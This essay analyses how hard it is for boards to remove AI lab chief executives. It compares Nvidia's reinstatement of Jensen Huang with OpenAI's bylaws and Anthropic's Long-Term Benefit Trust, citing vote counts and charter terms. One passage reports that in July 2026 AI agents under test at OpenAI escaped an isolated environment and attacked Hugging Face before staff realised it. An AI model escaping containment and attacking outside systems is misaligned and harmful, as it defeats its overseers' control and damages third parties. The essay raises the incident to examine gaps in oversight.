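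President Trump at first suggested that Nvidia hire Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, but changed his mind after watching the market and hearing from Musk and other executives, according to *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Trump told the Journal that he had wanted to call the board earlier but might not have succeeded then, because "the climate became more and more right as the company stock began to tumble". Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, he and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, the directors and their lawyers. Semafor reported that Trump dialled into a board meeting, but Trump said only that he had been represented at it.

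"The board decided to do what we wanted to do," he told CNBC afterwards, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers*. He likes to take credit, and the board may already have been willing. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that before that weekend the directors were privately telling the White House they were serious about bringing Huang back. They wanted protection first. The share price had probably made them willing, and the government then removed their best reason to refuse.

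#### The terms

The directors mainly asked for assurances about Huang. Officials told them that he was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not object to his return. The directors asked that the attorney general confirm this himself and that they get advance notice of what Trump would say in public. The White House made clear its assurances did not cover Alice Huang. These promises came from people who wanted Huang back. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had written a classified memo earlier in the year warning about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Rubio took no part in the talks, and CBS News reports that the outcome angered him.

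Huang returned immediately as president, chief executive and director, whereas Altman had to wait until 2024 for his board seat. No director left as part of the deal. Nvidia's announcement listed several safeguards: independent directors would finish the investigation into whether foreign spies had targeted Huang, a new committee would oversee national security and export controls, and the company would hire a chief compliance officer. But the investigation had begun before he resigned, and the board had set up the committee on 17 November, when it still said it would not take him back. Only the compliance post was new, and it soon became less independent. On 23 November the plan was for the officer to report to a board committee, but a week later, IBTimes UK noted, the officer was to report to the chief executive as well as the board.

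The directors also said they were satisfied with Huang's candour. According to Hindustan Times, he had spent hours with them that Sunday and had disclosed further affairs. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk objected that the board had not explained why it now found Huang credible after he had kept his relationships from it. Nvidia's directors gave no evidence of Huang's candour, just as OpenAI's directors had given none of Altman's lack of it when they dismissed him.

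Huang's position was still uncertain in early December. After his Senate testimony, some governance experts, investors and industry insiders told Reuters that he would find it hard to stay on, and senators talked of subpoenaing the directors, according to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026). Semafor reported that the directors were discussing whether to expand the board or replace some members. A person familiar with Nvidia's leadership told Bloomberg that the directors would be vulnerable if Huang retaliated, and would have even less leverage once the investigations ended.

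### What Nvidia's reversal means for OpenAI

Nvidia's shareholders elect its directors, and no nonprofit controls the company. Its board still gave up within 11 days. A board elected by shareholders can also lose a fight with a founder, so OpenAI's unusual structure, with its self-electing nonprofit board, cannot fully explain what happened there.

The two boards shared other weaknesses. Neither had a successor ready. The Straits Times calls finding one a primary responsibility that Nvidia's board had failed to meet. OpenAI's directors gave Murati less than a day's notice and replaced her two days later. Many people thought each founder was irreplaceable, and each had an ally with more power than the directors (Microsoft for Altman and the president of the United States for Huang).

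The Nvidia case also casts doubt on whether a better process would have saved OpenAI's directors. Nvidia's board hired outside investigators before Huang left. The board let him resign, its interim chief executive stayed loyal, and everyone knew the accusations against him from the newspapers. Yet his departure did not last either. But Nvidia's directors made one of OpenAI's mistakes by parting with him before the investigators had finished. His supporters could say that the board had acted without the facts, and the directors had no findings to answer them with.

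The comparison fails because the two boards serve different interests. Nvidia's directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, and the share price showed that shareholders badly wanted Huang back. If the directors honestly believed that he was no danger to national security, reinstating him was arguably their job. OpenAI's directors had told investors in writing that the mission came before profit. When they gave way to people with money at stake, they yielded to interests that OpenAI's structure was supposed to rank below the mission. Giving in to similar pressure can therefore be a defensible business decision at Nvidia but a failure of the check at OpenAI.

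Two famous reversals also cannot show how often removals fail. IBTimes Australia reports that Brian Krzanich of Intel and Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's both lost their jobs over relationships at work. Neither got his job back, and neither departure became a test of whether boards can control chief executives. Founders may be harder to keep out than hired managers, but Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, did not return as its chief executive.

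The Uber and Nvidia cases suggest that giving investors votes would not have saved OpenAI's board. Uber's investors used their votes to keep Kalanick out because they wanted him gone. Nvidia's best-known investors wanted Huang back, or at least wanted the option, and the market rewarded his return. OpenAI's investors were lobbying for Altman, so if they had been able to elect directors in November 2023, he would probably have been back sooner. Making a nonprofit board accountable to others would strengthen it against a lab leader only if they did not stand to lose money when the leader left.

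## Is OpenAI's chief executive easier or harder to remove now?

OpenAI's nonprofit had little money at stake when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. It reportedly held about 2% of the company, plus a right to profits above the investors' cap. After a restructuring in October 2025 it held 26%, and by September 2026 that stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who follow OpenAI's governance. If Altman's departure damaged the company, the nonprofit would now be among those losing the most money.

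The voting rules have changed too. Under bylaws that came to light during Musk's lawsuit, the for-profit company can dismiss its chief executive only if two thirds of its non-employee directors agree. The rule may add little protection for Altman, since it also seems to take away his own vote, and a determined board could probably satisfy or get round it. A repeat of 2023 is unlikely mainly because the present directors seem less inclined to remove him and have more to lose.

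### The board since the reinstatement

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when the WilmerHale review ended. Brockman did not, so Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *Our structure* listed seven other directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Larry Summers had left. In July OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the board.

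Of the ten, only D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. In the Bloomberg opinion column *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" because the new directors were pressing the company for investor returns. Not For Private Gain also points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI. Customers can lose faith in a chief executive, but they also want their supplier to avoid a crisis.

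### Who elects whom

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health and education. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

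OpenAI also had its own reason to keep some power with the nonprofit. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, which could help it resist hostile bids and overrule investors. Such rights protect whoever controls the board, so if the directors support Altman, the rights protect him from investors who want him out.

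When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC (the Group). The Foundation holds special Class N shares that give it the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. OpenAI has announced no change to how the Foundation governs itself, so the Foundation's directors presumably still choose one another, as they did in 2023.

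Investors gained a power they did not have in 2023. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) found that the Group's certificate of incorporation also lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft had about 27% of the shares, and employees, former employees and other investors had 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need Microsoft and more than four fifths of the rest. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could use this power to threaten individual directors but not to take over the board.

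Nearly all the directors sit on both boards. The exception is Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain made the narrower objection that the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors means little if the people using it are loyal mainly to the Group.

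The overlap between the company's board and the Foundation's is a weakness when the directors are too close to the company, because nobody above them can step in. It would matter less if the directors had already decided to dismiss Altman. Investors could not ask a separate parent board to replace them, because the same directors would also control the Foundation.

### What the attorneys general secured

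Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments about the new structure. The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding, which neither can end without the other's consent. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar terms. These bear most directly on control of the chief executive:

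- On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the Group's board, but receives all the information its directors regularly receive.
- Within a year, one more of the Foundation's existing directors had to serve on its board alone.
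- Most of the Group's directors must be independent of management, although the Group's board itself decides who counts as independent.
- The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to create any other shares that carry a vote for directors.
- California must have 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors.

California's memorandum contains no rule on how the Group dismisses its chief executive. Bonta and Jennings concentrated on ensuring that safety decisions follow the mission, so they did more to help directors overrule Altman than remove him.

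The committee has used this power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that someone at OpenAI can overrule management, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. If the delays were short and Altman did not mind them, they would be weak evidence that the committee can overrule him. Tyler Whitmer, one of the critics behind Not For Private Gain, told 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that he doubted whether the committee's four part-time members (Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) had the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars.

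The committee may also learn of dangers too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but did not say whether the committee had known about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee supervise the Group. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

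### The two-thirds rule

According to David Schizer, a Columbia University law professor who was Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, dismissing the chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the Group's non-employee directors since October 2025 (Shopifreaks, *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire*, 2026). Before then, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

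The bylaw's exact terms are uncertain because Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, was summarising evidence from one side's expert. The newsletter reported that Altman could keep his job with the support of only two other directors, on a board with seven voting members. Six of those seven were non-employees. If only those six can vote and four votes are enough to dismiss him, he needs three supporters. He would need only two, as the newsletter reported, if his own vote counted or if the bylaw required *more than* two thirds, because his opponents would then need five votes.

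The table compares the rule, assumed to require the votes of at least two thirds of all the non-employee directors, with a simple majority vote of the whole board, in which Altman could vote for himself.

| Board | Non-employee directors | Votes needed under the two-thirds rule | Votes needed under a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, November 2023 | 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| OpenAI Group, June 2026 | 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
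| OpenAI Group, after the July 2026 appointments | 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 9 |
| OpenAI Group, if one director then moves to the Foundation alone | 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 8 |

With six or seven non-employee directors, the two-thirds rule requires as many votes to remove Altman as a simple majority of the full board would, because excluding his vote offsets the higher threshold. On the nine-member board that OpenAI had after July, it requires one more. In each of these cases, three non-employee directors can block his removal.

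The rule would have made Altman much easier to dismiss in 2023. Any two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have dismissed him. Under the old rule, all three had to agree and they also needed Sutskever's vote. Altman and Brockman each had a vote, so they needed only one more to block a dismissal. To block one now, Altman needs three supporters, none of whom works for him.

Altman is still harder to remove in some respects. If the bylaw had excluded him from the vote and kept a simple majority, five of the eight non-employee directors could dismiss him instead of six. Six people are also harder to recruit in secret than the four needed in 2023, because each approach to a colleague risks a leak. But the 2023 directors had enough votes to remove Altman and still failed to keep him out.

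Shopifreaks also notes that only slightly more than a third of S&P 500 companies had supermajority rules by 2024, according to the shareholder advisory firm ISS. Those rules mostly cover shareholder votes on matters such as mergers and bylaw changes, so the figure is a poor guide to how unusual OpenAI's rule is.

Other details of the wording could change the result:

- If the rule counts only directors who attend the meeting, four votes out of six could be enough when two non-employee directors stay away.
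- If the two-thirds vote comes on top of Delaware's usual majority of the directors present, the 2023 directors would still have needed four votes at a full meeting, and the new rule would not have helped them.
- If a simple majority of the Group's board can amend the bylaw, five of the nine directors could repeal it and then dismiss Altman by an ordinary vote.
- If the rule covers dismissal but not suspension, the same five could suspend him while lawyers investigated.

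### Can the Foundation get round it?

The Foundation can probably get around the rule by changing who votes. Suppose five of the eight non-employee directors on the Group's board want to remove Altman and three do not, leaving the five one vote short. All five also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter has a vote. If he agrees with them, they have six of the ten votes, which is enough to remove one of Altman's three supporters from the Group's board if the Foundation decides by simple majority. The Group's board would then have seven non-employee directors, and five votes would be enough to remove Altman.

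This route reduces the number of votes Altman's opponents need by only one. Four directors and Kolter would have five of the ten votes on the Foundation's board, too few to remove anyone. A second Foundation-only director would help them more. If one of the eight moved to the Foundation alone, seven non-employee directors would remain on the Group's board, and dismissal would take five of their votes. If only four supported dismissal but both Foundation-only directors agreed with them, the six could use the Foundation's power to remove one of Altman's supporters from the Group's board. The four would then be two thirds of the six remaining non-employee directors, which is enough to dismiss him.

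The attorneys general's demand for a second Foundation-only director therefore matters to Altman's position, though they did not present it that way. The deadline was late October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet named anyone, and that the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards.

Using the Foundation in this way appears lawful from the text of the agreements, but it would look like a purge. Altman's supporters could sue, arguing that his opponents had used the Foundation to get around the Group's bylaws. The board struggled to explain one dismissal in 2023, and this time the directors would have to explain to staff and investors why they had removed a colleague as well as the chief executive.

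### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk tried to have a judge remove Altman. He had originally brought 26 claims against OpenAI and others. In January 2026 he told the court he wanted more than $100 billion from the nonprofit, payable to himself. On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he changed his demands. He now wanted the defendants to return their gains to the nonprofit, and he asked the court to do the following:

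- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their jobs;
- undo the October 2025 restructuring;
- order OpenAI to honour what Musk said were its original commitments, with future products, fundraising and corporate deals subject to the court's supervision.

In its reply, OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush". It argued that Musk had never asked for Altman's removal before and had produced no evidence for it, and that court supervision would displace the attorneys general. It also quoted Schizer, who had testified that his concern was "not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. His testimony weakened Musk's case for undoing the 2025 changes, but it does not affect the vote count under the two-thirds rule.

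OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to ask for Altman's removal from the board. Under California law, it said, only a fellow director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director. Musk had left the board in 2018 and was none of these. If OpenAI is right, a single director could ask a court to remove Altman without winning a vote. A successful case would remove him only from the nonprofit's board, and he could still be chief executive of the Group.

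Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki. The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never reached the question of whether to remove Altman. The law professors Murray and Andhov stressed in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that the jury also had not decided whether OpenAI strayed from its founding mission. Because the case turned on a missed deadline, the verdict is no evidence for or against Altman's conduct.

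### Altman's shares and a stock-market listing

Altman still held no direct stake in OpenAI in April 2026, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, he therefore cannot use shareholder votes to replace directors who oppose him. A grant of shares alone would not change that, because only the Foundation's Class N shares carry the right to appoint the Group's directors.

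Altman's other investments could give a board a reason to remove him. The 2023 directors had worried about how little they knew about these investments, and the new board promised to deal with the problem. But Mint reported that Altman had recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear-fusion company that was running short of cash and in which he is one of the largest investors. He had also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he owns shares. An undisclosed conflict of interest would be easier to document and explain to staff than a lack of candour, but directors would have little ground to object later to a conflict they had knowingly approved.

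OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. In April, Mint expected the sale in 2026, at a valuation of about $850 billion. By September, Not For Private Gain was citing reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner, and it called on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive the listing. The agreements make it hard to remove those powers quietly, because the Foundation would have to consent and give California notice. But the Foundation's board could choose to give up the powers, and California would then have to decide whether to challenge the change in court.

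If OpenAI were publicly listed and Altman left, its share price would give a daily measure of what his departure was costing, as Nvidia's did after Huang left. Outside shareholders would not gain control of the board. OpenAI had no public share price in 2023, but the threat to its tender offer gave some indication of the financial cost.

### Which of the 2023 pressures remain?

*Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review survey, attributed Altman's return to Microsoft and a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Microsoft would find it harder today to repeat its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. OpenAI now has thousands of employees, and hiring 3,000 of them at the average cost Microsoft estimated in 2023 would come to almost $100 billion. A rival could still hire the few hundred researchers who matter most, and staff could threaten to leave for several different companies, but they would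 find it harder to promise that everyone would stay together.

Employees may have more to lose from a crisis now. The 2023 tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the restructuring valued it at about $500 billion. The restructuring also replaced capped profits with ordinary shares, whose value has no upper limit. After a listing, employees who could sell on the open market would depend less on any single share sale. But those who still owned a lot of stock would have a strong reason to oppose a dismissal that might halve its price.

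Microsoft has gained in other ways. Not For Private Gain found that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI, so the directors can no longer use that exclusion to bargain. Microsoft can also vote as a shareholder to remove directors, and the other shareholders could not remove one against the Foundation's wishes without Microsoft's votes.

Other investors might not rescue Altman a second time. In April 2026 OpenAI's largest investors said they supported him, but Mint reported that some shareholders were privately questioning whether he should lead the company through a listing. If the share price rose on news of his departure, the directors would find it much easier to keep him out. He would then be easier to remove for disappointing investors, but OpenAI's founders wanted a different kind of check. Investors are unlikely to help directors remove a chief executive who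 is taking too many risks but making money.

The Foundation's own wealth gives its directors a reason to keep the chief executive that hardly existed in 2023. If OpenAI's value fell by 30%, as Nvidia's did after Huang left, the Foundation would lose about $60 billion. That is more than twice the $25 billion it has promised to spend on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Even a director who cared only about the mission could hesitate to risk that much charitable money.

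The attorneys general's terms protect directors from this pressure only on matters of safety and security, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it defines those. WilmerHale found that the 2023 dismissal was about trust, not safety. If the directors dismissed Altman again for misleading them, investors could argue that this was an ordinary business decision and that the Group's directors had to weigh shareholders' interests too. The directors would have a stronger case if they acted through the Foundation, where their duty to the mission covers everything they do. It would also help their case to show how his lack of candour had affected a particular safety decision.

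To show that, they would need good information. They have better access to it than the 2023 board had, because Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees. But he still depends largely on what the company's staff notice and pass on. Not For Private Gain reported significant turnover among OpenAI's safety staff, and the head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack. Experienced people who leave can speak more freely, but they no longer see what happens inside the company.

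The directors do have a plausible successor this time. Some of the shareholders who doubted Altman suggested Taylor, though Taylor has publicly backed Altman as "uniquely qualified" to lead the company. If Taylor became a candidate, he would have a personal interest in the vote and might have to abstain. If he abstained, removing Altman would take six of the other seven non-employee directors on the board as it stood after July, so two could block it.

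## Could Anthropic's trust remove its founders?

OpenAI's directors elected one another, so they had no one to back them when staff and investors wanted them out in November 2023. Anthropic's directors might have more support, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the right to fill four of the seven board seats. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the four directors it appoints can, and it can replace any of them who refuse. The trust cannot remove Amodei from the board. It is not known to have used its powers against any founder.

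### How the trust came to choose most of the board

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial interest in the company, so they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders.

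The trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of stock that only the trust holds. At first, the stock let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. OpenAI's directors also chose their successors, but those directors included Altman and Brockman, whereas no founder of Anthropic is a trustee.

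In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, now chairs the trust. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Shah praised for his background in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If he is right, the trustees could probably judge whether a chief executive was being honest with his board, which was the issue at OpenAI, but they would find it harder to judge for themselves whether he was wrong about a new model's safety.

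The trust's known acts so far are appointments to Anthropic's board. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique of the trust, quotes an announcement of the early appointment of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic said this gave the trust's appointees a majority, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion of whether the company would keep its promise.

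By 7 October the trust had lost its majority because one of its four board seats was empty, according to loops. Its remaining directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could apparently have decided the matter himself if the board had split three to three over dismissing him. An empty seat can therefore deprive the trust of its power over him, and it might struggle to find a good director quickly in a crisis.

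### What the founders gained before the listing

Anthropic's founders had no special voting share in the first draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it goes public. The National Law Review's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts, found that a later draft gave them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

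Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, amended it on 2 November and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a base offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the opening price of $111.50, the company was worth about $2 trillion.

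Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes:

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
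| F | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

The members of the Founder LLC are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four can direct the LLC's single Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues, and the founders can also vote their own Class A shares. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

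Amodei therefore has less personal control than Musk has at SpaceX. He needs the support of three of his six co-founders to win a vote, and four of them could use the share to vote him off the board, unless that decision requires more than a simple majority of the founders. His co-founders may be a stronger check on him than the public shareholders, but they are close to him. All seven left OpenAI together, some have known one another for more than a decade, and one is his sister.

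The founders' control has no expiry date, but the process of ending it begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust can keep its right to choose most of the directors, while Class A holders elect the rest. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

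The trust could therefore matter most after the founders have gone. Discussing OpenAI, the legal scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that people who design a company's governance should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so a few bad choices could be hard to undo.

### How a dismissal would work

The trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves, even if they concluded that he had misled the board about a dangerous model. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and that this would not change once it had appointed a majority of the board, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to dismiss him in the 2026 prospectus either.

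The trustees would have to rely on the four directors they elect. Under Delaware's usual rule, four votes are enough on a full board of seven, so all four would have to support the dismissal if both Amodeis and the third director opposed it. These four have their own duties as directors of a public benefit corporation, and each would need to decide independently that he should go rather than act as the trustees' agent.

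If one of the four refused, the trust could remove that director and elect someone else. The newcomer would be under pressure to cast a decisive vote within days, and Amodei could argue that someone in that position had not studied the evidence. This could cause legal trouble. Anthropic told investors that its directors have protection from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions and consider all the interests they must balance, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

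The trustees could prepare in private, but the board vote would be hard to keep from the founders. To act, the board must either meet or get written consent from every director, and both Amodeis are directors. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board. Anthropic's directors cannot avoid this by first removing the Amodeis from the board, an option OpenAI's directors apparently had with Altman and Brockman.

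One of the trust's four seats may also carry a condition. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and Mowshowitz calls one of the seats "trickier" than the others. If the founders had to approve that seat's director, the trust could be sure of only three of the seven votes, and could not dismiss Amodei without the vote of someone acceptable to them. If the condition only concerned a director's qualifications, it would make little difference.

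Amodei would remain a director even after a successful vote, so he could still read board papers and vote on his successor. Altman, by contrast, lost his board seat along with his job. Only the general shareholder vote, which the founders control, could remove Amodei from the board.

Amodei's place in the Founder LLC might be less secure. Each "continuing" founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a founder has to work at Anthropic to count as continuing, Amodei would also lose his part in the Class F vote if he were dismissed. The other six could then split evenly, which would usually leave the decision to Class A holders. On that reading, the trust's directors could end the founders' control by dismissing five of them and waiting about 18 months, but few boards would dismiss so many of a company's leaders to win a dispute with them.

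The founders might be able to block a dismissal in advance by changing the company's bylaws. Delaware law lets shareholders amend bylaws, and a bylaw can raise the number of directors needed for a decision. Unless Anthropic's charter prevents this, the founders could use their 50.1% to require five votes out of seven to dismiss a chief executive. The trust's four directors would then be one vote short. OpenAI's two-thirds rule shows that a company can adopt such a rule without most people noticing. Anthropic's founders would have to adopt theirs before the directors voted, so a leak from the trustees could let them act in time.

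### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic and that "with the employees they can overrule the Long Term Benefit Trust". If so, Amodei's allies might be able to undo his dismissal by taking away the trust's power.

Delaware's default rules would not let the founders take away the trust's rights through a shareholder vote alone. A board normally has to propose a change to the company's charter before shareholders can vote on it, and the holders of a class of stock can block a change that takes away that class's rights. The trust elects most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so it would have two chances to stop the change. The founders' 50.1% would not be enough, even if every employee agreed with them. They would need a special clause in the charter, or in the agreement that governs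 the trust, letting shareholders make the change without the trustees' consent.

An earlier version of the charter had such a clause. AI Lab Watch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that shareholders could change the terms of the trust in either of these ways:

- with the support of a majority of the founders' voting common stock, a majority of the Series A preferred stock (which early investors held) and a majority of the other voting preferred stock;
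- with 75% of all general voting power, leaving out any votes attached to the trust's own stock.

The first route required the founders and two groups of investors to agree. The second did not require the founders' consent if enough other shareholders agreed. Neither required the trustees' consent, although a different threshold was due to apply a year after the trust's power reached its final stage.

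By October 2026 the override was no longer in the charter, according to loops. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes. But loops assumed that shareholders could still dissolve the trust under the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement, so the assumption does not establish that shareholders have this power or how many votes they would need.

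Anthropic then rewrote the charter again for its listing and introduced Class E, the employees' stock. This somewhat supports Mowshowitz's reading. Employees can vote their Class E shares only on limited matters, and he reports that the class expires when the founders' Class F share does, which suggests that Anthropic designed the two to work together. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangement has its own conditions for amendment. KSL found that Anthropic had planned for the possibility that Class T stock would go away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

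The threshold is still unclear. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic refers only to "certain limited matters", and Mowshowitz's list of takeaways gives no percentage. A simple majority of Class E would be easy to reach in a crisis, given that nearly all of OpenAI's staff took Altman's side within days in 2023. If four founders and half of the employees' votes were enough to strip the trust of its powers, a dismissal of Amodei might not last any longer than Altman's did. If the trustees also had to consent, the founders and employees could not overrule them, and Mowshowitz would be wrong.

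If the old 75% rule applied to general votes today, the Class F share would supply two thirds of the votes the founders needed. For the rest, they would need about half of the Class A votes, including their own. Public investors worried about the share price could well provide them. Nothing public shows that the 75% threshold survived the listing, but the founders' 50.1% of the vote would have made it much easier to reach.

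A vote by employees could be more dangerous to the trust than a threat to resign. OpenAI's staff had to convince the directors that hundreds of them would quit, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote to support the founders without giving up their jobs. However, Mowshowitz says that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The largest donors would therefore have the most votes, and they might care more about Anthropic's mission than the average employee does. They would still have a reason to protect the share price, because the charities they support would lose money if it fell.

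### The case for the design, and the case against

Critics questioned the trust's independence long before the founders had a special share. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, written after its author had seen the earlier charters, said that these concerns "all still stand in some form", though the author was slightly reassured to find nothing worse.

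Some power to override the trustees is easy to defend, because they choose their own successors and somebody would have to be able to replace them if they became corrupt or incompetent. No voter or shareholder can remove them, and the 2023 crisis showed how much damage a few unaccountable directors could do to a company. But shareholders could also use an override against good trustees, and trustees who try to remove a popular founder may look bad to almost everyone with a vote. A long delay before any override took effect would reduce this danger by giving the trustees time to publish their evidence.

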